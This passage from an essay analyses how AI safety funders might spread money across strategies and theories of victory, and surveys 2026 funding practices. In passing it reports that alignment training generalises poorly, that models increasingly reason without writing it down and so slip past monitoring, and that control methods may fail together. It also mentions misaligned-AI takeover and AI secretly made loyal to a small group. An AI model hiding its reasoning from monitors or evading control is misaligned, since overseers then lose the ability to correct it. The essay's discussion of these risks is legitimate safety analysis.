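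According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the programme ended up with six vaccine candidates on three platforms, and the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. That December, regulators authorised the Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech vaccines, both about 95% effective. Both used messenger RNA, a platform that no licensed vaccine had used before. Only one of the three platforms had already produced licensed vaccines. At the end of January 2021, neither of its two candidates had authorisation and one had not begun its final trials, so a government that had backed only that platform would still have had no authorised vaccine.

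The candidates were less independent than their different platforms suggest. All six trained the immune system to recognise the same target, the virus's spike protein. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance of success, six would have a 74% chance of producing at least one vaccine, and 18 would have a 98% chance. But if there had been a 20% chance that the spike protein was the wrong target, no number of candidates could have raised the chance of success above 80%. The companies also relied on the same strained supply chains. GAO reports that one facility waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that would normally have shipped within a week.

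Some economists wanted the world to bet on many more vaccines. Marginal Revolution's *AcceleratingHT* (2020) describes a plan by Michael Kremer, Susan Athey and others to build factories for 15 to 20 candidates before any had won approval. They expected most of this capacity to go to waste, but the pandemic was costing the world economy $350 billion a month. Economist Alex Tabarrok's congressional testimony, *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021* (Mercatus Center), put the proposed spending at about $150 billion worldwide. At that rate of loss, the plan would have paid for itself if it ended the pandemic two weeks sooner. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) concluded that governments that need vaccines quickly should pay for capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

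This is a case for spending more money, not for dividing a fixed amount more widely. The economists could propose 18 candidates because the losses were so large that even a small chance of an earlier vaccine justified another factory. An AI safety funder with $100 million can add a project only by taking money from other projects.

*Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) studied a problem more like that funder's. Gouglas and Marsh advised a non-profit on how to choose among 16 vaccine technology projects under several possible budgets. Experts gave the projects low chances of success, and their estimates overlapped so much that it was hard to tell which project was best. The people consulted also saw decreasing returns to funding more projects of the same type. Both findings favour spreading the money across types.

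Vaccine funders had two further advantages. Large trials gave them clear results within months, and a candidate that failed in those trials mostly just wasted money, whereas a failed AI safety strategy could do more damage.

### Partial success and backfire

A funder's attitude to risk matters again when some ways of surviving are better than others. Suppose strategy A has a 50% chance of being workable and leads to a good future worth 100. Strategy B has an 80% chance of being workable but leads to a poorer future worth 50. B might be a permanent halt to AI development that keeps people safe but gives up most of what advanced AI could do for them. If both succeed, people get the good future. As before, the funder has ten units to spend, spending x units on a workable strategy gives it a 1 − e^(−0.3x) chance of success, and the two strategies are independent.

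| What the funder wants | Units to A | Units to B | Chance of the good future | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest expected value | 5.7 | 4.3 | 41% | 25% |
| The highest score with squared probabilities | 4.8 | 5.2 | 38% | 23% |
| The lowest chance of catastrophe | 2.7 | 7.3 | 28% | 21% |

All three funders diversify because either strategy could be a dead end. Caution only changes how much they give to each. The more cautious funders move money from A to B, accepting a smaller chance of the good future in return for a smaller chance of catastrophe. Even squaring the probabilities, a fairly strong form of caution, shifts less than one unit out of ten.

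In other cases, whether to concentrate at all depends on attitude to risk. Kitcher considers scientists choosing between two rival theories, one of which is true. If they all commit to the more likely theory, they gain a large benefit if it is true and lose as much if it is false. If they divide their effort, they either settle the question and gain a smaller benefit or end up where they started. Suppose committing gains or loses 100, settling the question gains 50, and dividing the effort has a 60% chance of settling it. If the favoured theory has a 70% chance of being true, committing is worth 40 on average and dividing is worth 30, so a risk-neutral community should commit. If a cautious community squares the probability of the better outcome, committing scores −2 and dividing scores 18, so it should divide.

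When the favoured theory has only a 51% chance of being true, committing to it is worth 2 units on average. Even a risk-neutral community should then divide its effort if doing so has more than a 4% chance of settling the question.

A strategy can also backfire. One AI safety researcher wrote that only two kinds of safety work seem robustly good: the theory of how intelligent agents reason, and research into how AI models work internally. The researcher couldn't tell whether tests for dangerous abilities, common methods of training models to behave well, and almost all governance work were helping or doing harm.

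If backfiring only makes catastrophe more likely, there are still just two outcomes, and everyone should choose the allocation with the highest chance of survival. But the risk of backfiring can change which allocation that is. Suppose that funding B in case 2 might cause a catastrophe that even A's success couldn't prevent. The even split is still better than putting everything into A as long as the chance of this is below about 18%.

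A funder who backs many independent strategies benefits when any one success would save everyone, but raises the risk of ruin if each strategy could do irreversible harm. For example, ten strategies that each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe have a 26% chance of causing at least one.

If a strategy could lead to something worse than extinction, a cautious funder may reject the plan with the higher chance of survival. Suppose a safe plan gives a 60% chance of a good future, worth 100, and otherwise leads to extinction, worth 0. A bolder plan raises the chance of a good future to 70%, but has an 8% chance of leaving a cruel regime in permanent control, worth -100. The bolder plan is worth 62 on average and the safe plan 60, so a risk-neutral funder should choose the bolder one. Suppose the cautious funder weights each improvement over the worst outcome by the square of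 the probability of doing at least that well. The bolder plan then scores 34 and the safe plan 36, so this funder should choose the safe plan, even though it raises the chance of extinction from 22% to 40%.

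## How independent are the theories of victory, and how well can they be judged?

The benefit of splitting money between two strategies depends largely on whether they would fail for the same reasons. No theory of victory for AI safety has yet succeeded or failed, so funders can't measure this from past results and have to infer it from each theory's assumptions.

### What each theory depends on

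Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compare nine theories of victory, or "strategic visions", in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. They rate each for feasibility and for how well it deals with three risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. BlueDot's course outline *Visions of Victory* explains that the nine differ in whether companies or governments control AI development, and in how centralised that development is.

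The research group Convergence Analysis discusses three theories: a halt, defensive acceleration, and a single controlling AI system, which it calls an "AI leviathan". Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists five. The lists overlap, and merging them with a list from MIRI leaves about seven theories.

| Theory of victory | How it would work | What it most depends on |
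|---|---|---|
| Halt | Governments stop work on the most powerful systems until people know how to make them safe | International agreement |
| Dominance | One country, usually the United States, gets far ahead and uses its lead to make AI safe and restrain others | Alignment that is easy enough to solve within the lead |
| AI leviathan | One well-controlled system enforces limits on all the others | Alignment that works the first time |
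| Defensive acceleration | Protective technology stays ahead of attack | Time for society to adopt the defences |
| International standards | Countries develop AI separately, under inspection | Governments that can write and enforce good rules |
| Joint project | Several countries build advanced AI together | International agreement, with no outsider far ahead |
| Mutual sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to damage rival projects | Projects that rivals can see and reach |

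A country with a two-year lead can spend up to two years making its systems safe before a rival catches up, which doesn't help if alignment takes ten years. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024) considers how the best strategy changes with the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AI can fully replace a remote worker. If more than 20 years remain, Martin and colleagues favour cooperative development, a mixture of regulation, international agreements and defensive technology, however hard alignment is. If less than five years remain and alignment is easy, they lean towards dominance. If alignment is very hard and time is fairly short, they favour a halt, because it doesn't matter who builds a system that nobody can control.

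They also favour a halt if advanced AI is extremely close, even if alignment is fairly easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. Their example of "extremely close" was 2027, then three years away. Yet they consider a halt the hardest of the three strategies to achieve, and it needs the most persuasion, so their advice relies more on the hardest strategy when there is less time to carry it out.

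Convergence Analysis proposes that the leviathan isn't worth building if the first such system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a halt is to succeed without it. This test compares the wrong probabilities. If the system has a 40% chance of pursuing bad goals and a halt has a 30% chance of succeeding, the leviathan fails the test despite having a 60% chance of being safe. A better test would compare the chance of a good future under each plan, taking into account the chance that people survive even if a halt fails and the danger that nobody could correct a mistake in the leviathan's design.

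*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four scenarios by how much of each risk they involve. In one of these, "Light touch", private companies develop AI with little regulation, roughly as they do now.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
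| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and other analysts might rate the scenarios differently. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, but the four ratings leave this out because they describe each plan once it is in place. Delaney and colleagues rate feasibility separately.

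A funder has to consider both how likely a plan is to happen and how risky it would be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a halt and 50% without one, and a grant would raise the chance of a halt from 5% to 6%. The grant would reduce the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the same money could instead cut the risk from a national project from 50% to 48%, and there is a 40% chance of such a project. That would reduce the overall risk by 0.8 points. The money does more good when spent on the more dangerous plan, because that plan is much more likely to happen.

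### Theories that would fail together

Dominance, the leviathan and a joint project all end with somebody running a very powerful AI system, which nobody can do safely if alignment proves too hard. They differ in whether one country, one machine or a group of countries is in charge, so a funder who backs all three has diversified against political failure but is still exposed to a failure of alignment.

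Defensive acceleration depends less on solving alignment. An air filter works either way, but the broader plan relies on AI systems to find software flaws, detect outbreaks and counter attacks. A halt depends on alignment least at first, though Barnett and Scher concede that it is not a complete strategy. They think the research needed to resume development safely could take decades.

Several theories also assume that training a frontier model will keep requiring many thousands of advanced chips, which inspectors can count and rivals can sabotage. If a small, cheap cluster were enough, a halt and international standards would become very hard to enforce, mutual sabotage would lose its targets, and a dominant country would struggle to keep others from catching up. Cooperative development would suffer less, because Martin and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually and,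 in their version, aim to have defences ready first.

A halt and defensive acceleration therefore complement each other fairly well. A halt would give people time to build defences, which would still be useful if the halt broke down. Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration may work better alongside a plan such as a halt than on its own. But it also notes that if defenders need an international agreement to slow offensive technology, they face the same obstacles as campaigners for a halt.

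Alignment research and a halt might even tend to succeed in opposite circumstances, which would make backing both close to ideal for a funder. If alignment turns out to be hard, frightening failures could persuade governments to stop. But Martin and colleagues list as an open question whether difficult alignment would produce warning shots or hidden failures. If the failures stay hidden, alignment could fail without creating any support for a halt.

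A recent observation from Anthropic is relevant to most of these plans. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similarly disappointing result. In realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI got about the same alignment scores as one trained on documents about misbehaving AI.

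If good behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence of good behaviour in new ones, neither a national project nor a joint one can be confident of using its lead safely, and a leviathan is too dangerous to try. A funder should then lower its estimates for all three together. The finding would also make a halt more valuable, though not necessarily more likely.

Developers could fall back on monitoring, but that may be getting harder too. Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that even optimists about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, but the essay suggests the timing is "highly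 correlated across different methods". Ten teams working on ten such methods may therefore give much less protection than ten independent methods would.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, reports that training models on scenarios like those in a test reduced bad behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Teaching models why they should behave well generalised better. So Lindsey's remark describes how current methods often perform, but better methods may exist.

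### Theories that conflict

Some theories conflict. According to Parikh, defensive acceleration works better if AI spreads quickly, because more people can then build and use defences. But dominance requires the leading country to keep its methods secret. Delaney and colleagues also say that increasing America's lead over China looks less useful if the goal is to preserve an international balance of power.

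One such dispute is over whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Supporters of dominance such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, think a race is unavoidable and want the United States to win it. Davidson and Hadshar examined how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

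A merger would reduce racing between Western companies. But regulation might do that too, and competition sometimes encourages companies to make their products safer. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, but China might respond by merging its own projects, leaving the gap no larger. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies.

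Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. With no Western rival at the same level, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover that someone had secretly made the AI loyal to a small group. The project could promise to sell access widely and accept checks on its power, but without competitors it could break those promises more easily. Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", though they stress how uncertain they are and say that readers shouldn't be very confident in a merger.

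They also put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing, but wouldn't necessarily favour a merger. Barnett and Scher think misaligned AI is the default outcome, yet they oppose a national project, partly because they expect it to join an arms race.

A funder who is unsure about the merger can't hedge by giving $5 million to a campaign for it and $5 million to a campaign against it, because the campaigns would mostly cancel each other out, whereas two independent research programmes can both succeed. Davidson and Hadshar recommend work that would help with either outcome, and governance structures that avoid the worst features of each. But they note that a well-run single project and well-regulated separate projects both depend on the US government doing a good job, so both may go wrong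 if it does a bad one.

### Measures that help under most theories

Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of the nine visions. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could wipe out a country's lead, get around a halt, or put a dangerous system in the hands of terrorists. Mutual sabotage is an awkward case because, as Barnett and Scher explain, it needs security good enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to watch and damage each other's projects.

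Barnett and Scher also want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop AI development on demand. They expect the world to need it, but argue that it should appeal even to people who aren't worried about alignment, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other threats. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly advise governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building up their ability to act later. Convergence Analysis suggests raising public awareness and strengthening organisations that work on AI governance.

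A funder can also favour theories that leave room to change course. Martin and colleagues think countries could move from cooperative development to either dominance or a halt, but that an arms race would be hard to call off. Countries could also move from a halt back to cooperative development, but this would be risky because chips would keep improving during the halt, so lifting the restrictions could lead to a sudden jump in what AI can do.

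Broadly useful measures aren't always the best use of money. Suppose one such measure adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival whichever theory is right, while a specialised grant adds 4 points if its theory is right and nothing otherwise. The specialised grant is better if its theory has more than a 25% chance of being right. Parikh also doubts that many goals suit every plan, because a policy's usefulness often depends on the plan it belongs to. Convergence Analysis says that if there are few broadly useful measures, it may be better to go "all in" on one theory or a small group of compatible ones.

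### How estimates mislead the people who use them

All these comparisons rely on probabilities that people find very hard to judge. Convergence Analysis describes a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress, run by the prediction site Metaculus, in which the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. On a different set of AI questions, the site's yes-or-no forecasts had an average error score of 0.207, where 0 is perfect and answering "50%" to everything would score 0.25. In a later tournament, AI experts and forecasters with outstanding records spent months debating the risk of extinction from AI, with rewards for persuading each other, but their estimates didn't converge.

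Even a funder whose estimates are right on average should expect the option it chooses to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that evaluators tend to overestimate the value of the option that looks best.

Suppose three grants would each do exactly 2 units of good. The funder's estimates are unbiased but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the estimates are 1.4, 2.1 and 3.2, the funder picks the third grant and expects 3.2 units, but gets 2. Across many such choices, the highest estimate averages 2.85 units, so the funder overestimates the chosen grant by an average of 0.85 units. With 30 equally good grants, the average overestimate would be about 2 units.

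The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figures covers three options with evenly spaced true values. The results below are in the units of the example.

| Gap between each option and the next | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| None | All are equally good | 0.85 |
| 1 unit | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 units | 92% | 0.21 |
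| 3 units | 98% | 0.07 |

Smith and Winkler's remedy, "disciplined skepticism", is to move each estimate towards what similar options usually achieve, and to move uncertain estimates further. Suppose similar grants do 3 units of good on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A well-studied proposal is estimated at 5 units, with a typical error of 1, and a speculative one at 8, with a typical error of 4. The standard Bayesian correction reduces the first estimate to 4.6 and the second to 4.0, so the well-studied proposal now ranks higher.

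If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the curse by itself is no reason to diversify. But it strengthens the case for diversifying where returns diminish. For example, two proposals might have estimates of 8 and 6, each with a typical error of 2. On those estimates, returns to the first would have to fall by 25% before the next dollar should go to the second. The correction lowers the estimates to 5.5 and 4.5, so a fall of 18% is enough.

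This works better for individual grants than for theories of victory. A funder can look up how its past fellowships turned out, but nobody has a record of what halts or joint AI projects usually achieve, so the funder has to guess the average as well.

The correction also doesn't remove mistakes that all the evaluators share. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which young researchers can get trained, find funding and publish their work without leaving its "ideological island". If the evaluators all learned the same mistaken assumptions there, asking 20 of them instead of two won't correct those assumptions.

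### What there is still time to learn

Testing approaches before choosing among them is worth less when little time is left. Suppose a funder spends the same amount every year until dangerous AI arrives. Approach A is familiar and would do 6 units of good a year with the whole budget. Approach B is new and has a 25% chance of doing 12 units a year and a 75% chance of doing 2, an average of 4.5. Returns don't diminish, and the funder can find out how good B is by giving it half the budget for two years.

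| Years left | Expected good from A alone | Expected good from testing B first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.5 |

Testing sacrifices an expected 1.5 units however much time remains, but with less time left, the funder has fewer years to use the result. With three years left the test only breaks even, and with less than that the funder should stay with A. A cheaper test would be worthwhile even with somewhat less time. If a tenth of the budget were enough to reveal B's quality in two years, the funder would gain from testing with anything over 2.2 years left.

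Some theories are also easier to test than others. A foundation can pay engineers to try out a method for checking how a data centre uses its chips, but it can't run a small trial to find out whether the United States and China would sign a treaty and stick to it.

Failed research can be informative too. Convergence Analysis points to Anthropic's account of a pessimistic scenario, in which the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem can't be solved. But such a warning only helps if somebody can still change course, so it would help a country already committed to an arms race much less than one that had built an Off Switch.

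### Different projects and weak projects

Krakovna called for a portfolio of research in 2017, when researchers disagreed about whether future AI would resemble existing systems closely enough to test safety methods on them, or whether they needed more theory. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions, so she defended MIRI's theoretical work, which was controversial but combined assumptions that no other group was exploring. MIRI has since turned to campaigning for a halt, which shows that a portfolio relying on one group to cover an assumption can lose that coverage when the group changes its plans.

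An essay posted on the EA Forum in May 2026 goes further, arguing that now that AI safety has plenty of money, the main danger is overlooking the right projects rather than funding the wrong ones. If advanced AI may arrive soon, the essay argues, funders should make "uncorrelated bets" by supporting people with different worldviews and different ideas of what counts as knowledge, not just people working on different topics. For example, someone who sees AI as a tool will look for ways to control it, while someone who thinks in terms of relationships may try to make it care about people. The essay also counts strengthening democracy as AI safety work, since a well-functioning democracy could be trusted to regulate AI.

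The essay is right that a grant process that requires clear predictions will favour familiar kinds of work, and shared training among reviewers makes this worse. But its best example suggests that ordinary methods can evaluate unusual projects without a new theory of knowledge. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The resulting model was as capable as, and less biased than, one that followed principles written by Anthropic's own experts.

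A project that is unlikely to work also adds little, however much it differs from the others. Suppose a funder's existing projects have a 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and one success is enough. A new project with a 2% chance of success adds nothing if it works only when the others do. If it is independent of them, it adds 1.2 percentage points. If it works only when all the others fail, it adds 2 points, which is the most it can add. If the same money would add 1.5 points by strengthening the existing projects, an independent project would need a 2.5% chance of success to match that. A reviewer can't reliably tell 2% from 2.5%, but may be able to tell either from 0.1%.

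Krakovna guarded against hopeless projects by limiting the portfolio to reasonable assumptions. She also mentioned awarding grants by lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check. The 2026 essay would instead postpone much of the judgement. It suggests small grants chosen by people with varied backgrounds, criteria agreed when the money is awarded, and a review after 6 to 12 months, with more money for projects that show unexpected value. This limits the money lost on each mistake, but somebody still has to supervise the projects and decide which to expand.

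Short timelines support only part of the essay's argument. A project that covers a neglected assumption can still be a useful hedge when little time is left, provided it could produce something before dangerous AI arrives. But the essay also recommends that funders try many things, see what emerges and adapt, which takes time. A 12-month trial followed by expansion is feasible with ten years left, but with two years left, half the time would be gone before the funder knew which projects to expand. New teams would still have to hire people and do the work.

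## How do AI safety funders spread their money in 2026?

One organisation supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so the strategies the field pursues depend heavily on how that funder divides its budget. A bulletin for grant seekers lists eleven funders, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
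| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $63 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1,793 million |

Two of the smaller funders have only one figure each, so both years include the same $13 million for them. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 56%. Its spending more than doubles, but the other funders' combined spending grows faster.

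The 2026 column includes a lot of guesswork. The bulletin's compiler estimated the figure for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, by doubling the amount Longview had moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced only $130 million in grants. If neither gave any more, the total would be about $1.5 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share would be two-thirds.

Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own, and another fund gives through Manifund's platform. The repeated sums are small, but the eleven funders have fewer than eleven independent sources. The newest, Lightcone Commons, got its first money partly from Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's budget, and partly from Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

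Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, which is lower than the bulletin's figure for 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figures differ mainly because they cover different grants. Coefficient Giving counted its work on technical safety, security and bringing people into the field. The bulletin's compiler added up the public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general, and had no figure for unpublished grants.

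### Large bets in a diversified budget

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) that its approach to AI was diversified, had no "single theory of change", and favoured work that would help in many different futures. He also warned that its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could use more money later. That giving is instead on track to nearly triple. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025.

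Much of that growth comes from very large grants. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest AI safety grant ever, and slightly more than its technical safety team gave in all of 2025 through more than 200 grants. Its staff also recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these three grants equal about 30% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year, although the money will last the recipients several years.

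The three grants don't all depend on the same assumption. Redwood's work could still help if Resolution fails to find a reliable way to align AI, and Epoch's data are useful to people with very different plans. But all three organisations mainly produce research and information, which would bring about a halt only if other people used it to persuade governments.

Coefficient Giving also hedges against uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for its arrival within the next few years, while the other AI teams work on particular subjects and spread their funding across different timelines.

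A separate team makes sense because a funder that judges each grant by its average value could easily neglect the short-timeline case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives soon. A quick project would do 10 units of good if it arrives soon and 2 otherwise, while a slow project would do nothing if it arrives soon and 8 otherwise. The slow project is better on average, by 5.6 units to 4.4. If every team compared its first grants this way, they would all choose slow projects and have nothing ready if dangerous AI arrived soon. That would be the right choice only if returns to slow projects didn't fall as they received more money. If returns do fall, some quick projects are worth funding, and somebody has to look for them.

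### Hits and worldviews

Coefficient Giving has two long-standing principles about risk. The first, "hits-based giving", accepts that many grants will fail as long as a few have very large successes. Cari Tuna, who chairs the organisation and is married to Moskovitz, defends this approach in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She points to donors who backed research that led to the birth control pill and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution. She says a portfolio with one success like that would be extraordinary, even if its other bets failed. But she denies that the organisation inherently prefers risk, noting that it also pays for proven malaria medicine.

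This is risk neutrality about value, applied to one grant at a time. A funder who makes enough grants can follow it with little risk of achieving nothing overall. Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025. If the results were independent and each grant had a 4% chance of becoming a big success (the figure Lewars borrowed from venture capital), Coefficient Giving could expect about nine big successes, and the chance of having none would be 1 in 10,000. With ten grants of $100 million each, the chance of having none would be 66%, unless larger grants were more likely to succeed.

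One early success was a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. It became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving discloses that Berger's wife works at MATS.

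The second doctrine, "worldview diversification", means giving substantial money to work supported by each of several plausible sets of values and beliefs, even if one set seems most likely to be right. Someone who puts great weight on future generations may favour work on AI risk, while someone who wants solid evidence may favour malaria nets. Within a cause, Coefficient Giving tries to make the last dollar do the same amount of good wherever it goes, which is what a risk-neutral funder facing diminishing returns should do. This is much harder across worldviews, because people who disagree about what matters have no common unit of good. A funder can still set a budget for each worldview without settling that disagreement.

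Worldview diversification mostly spreads money among causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety. It doesn't specify how AI teams should split their money between alignment and efforts to halt AI development. A funder could follow it and still spend its whole AI budget on one theory of victory.

Tuna says the AI work involves finding out what the most advanced systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people. Tallinn has different priorities, including speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. His Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore broadens the range of plans that get funded, but it accounts for less than 2% of the expected total for 2026. The funders' totals don't show how much money goes to each theory of victory.

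Berger also wants his staff to do more than choose among applications. He writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after staff had found a founder or helped set up the organisation. He acknowledges that this approach may lead funders to think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. Seeding new organisations can fill gaps that nobody applies to fill. But if the same few dozen people think of the projects, recruit the founders and approve the money, the projects are more likely to share those people's mistakes.

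### Funders that let evaluators disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduces that danger by giving several evaluators separate influence over the money. Each evaluator estimates how much good every applicant would do with successive amounts of funding. A program then simulates the evaluators taking turns giving small sums to whichever applicant they think would do the most good with the next dollar, given what it has already received. The donor decides how much weight each evaluator gets. An organisation can therefore win a grant even if only one or two evaluators are enthusiastic about it.

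The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that supports individuals and new projects, has used average scores instead. Its managers rated applications from −5 to +5 and, by one account, approved those with an average above 2.9. Suppose five managers all give a familiar project 3, while two give a strange project 5 and three give it 0. The familiar project gets funded, but the strange one averages 2 and doesn't. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system, the two managers who liked the strange project would put their share of the money into it.

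That helps a field that wants uncorrelated bets, but it also lets more mistakes through. If each of ten evaluators has an independent 5% chance of falling for a worthless project, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. If the project merely fails, the fund loses only money. If it could do serious harm, the fund should give the sceptics' scores more weight.

Regranting goes further by giving individuals their own budgets. Manifund's regrantors decide independently, publish everything, and can send money within days. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants, slightly more than Coefficient Giving made with about 67 times as much money.

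| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $390,000 |
| Manifund | 234 | $26,000 |

Berger is lukewarm about regranting. Coefficient Giving regrants on a large scale where it sees a particular reason, for example through GiveWell, but he doubts that moving grantmakers onto another organisation's payroll saves much. Regranting can still be worthwhile at the same cost if the regrantors notice things that Coefficient Giving's staff would miss. But ten regrantors with the same training and friends may choose much the same projects as a central team.

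### Do too few people decide, too informally?

In 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group published a long attack on how AI safety funders choose grants. Several of them had turned his group down, and it had just closed for lack of money, so he had a grievance. He had also spent five years refereeing public grants for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result. He checked the backgrounds of staff at five large AI safety funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

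His main complaint was that funders made subjective decisions and gave reasons too vague for anyone to check. Coefficient Giving had told him, without providing scores or benchmarks, that his group was good at developing policy ideas but that its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. He suspected that grantmakers with research backgrounds were favouring research over advocacy without realising it. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

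The funders' staff gave him different replies. One worried that groups would chase published targets, perhaps by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional aides. Another said his fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately employed people with different principles. A third had once wanted to estimate how much each grant reduced the chance of catastrophe, but concluded that this was too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement. Coefficient Giving did publish criteria, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but it applied them "holistically".

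Written scores would at least make the judgements easier to check, and averaging several people's scores can reduce errors. If four people made independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores would halve the 0.85-unit overestimate in the earlier example of three equally good grants. But a points system wouldn't help if all four shared a bias towards research, or if nobody knew which results deserved points. It is much harder to find out whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely than whether a homeless shelter provided the beds it promised.

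The critic's case is stronger for advocacy than for speculative research, because funders can count amended bills and ask officials whether a group influenced them. Longview says it makes numerical predictions about the grants it recommends. If every funder did this and later published the results, applicants and donors could see whose judgement to trust.

The other common criticism is that too few people make the decisions. The bulletin lists 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving (about $14 million of expected 2026 grants per person), 13 at Longview ($27 million each) and two at the OpenAI Foundation ($125 million each). In a job advertisement this spring, Coefficient Giving said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

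One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hired less experienced people for a month or two and distributed millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this worked, and that the fund should stop if it didn't.

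A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that good organisations could have funding gaps because they wanted to rely less on Coefficient Giving, had more use for money than when it last reviewed them, or were waiting for a review. Extra money might also do some good, but less than the alternatives. He added that much of his new staff's time would go into working out what was missing and finding founders, which takes far longer than judging applications. This explains part of the shortage. But temporary evaluators could help review the promising organisations on the waiting list, and he didn't explain why Coefficient Giving shouldn't try them.

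Coefficient Giving has made its decisions faster. It says that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed matters a lot if dangerous AI may be only a few years away. Requiring fewer approvals also makes it easier to fund unusual projects, but it increases the risk of missing a problem with a bad one.

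### Income from AI companies

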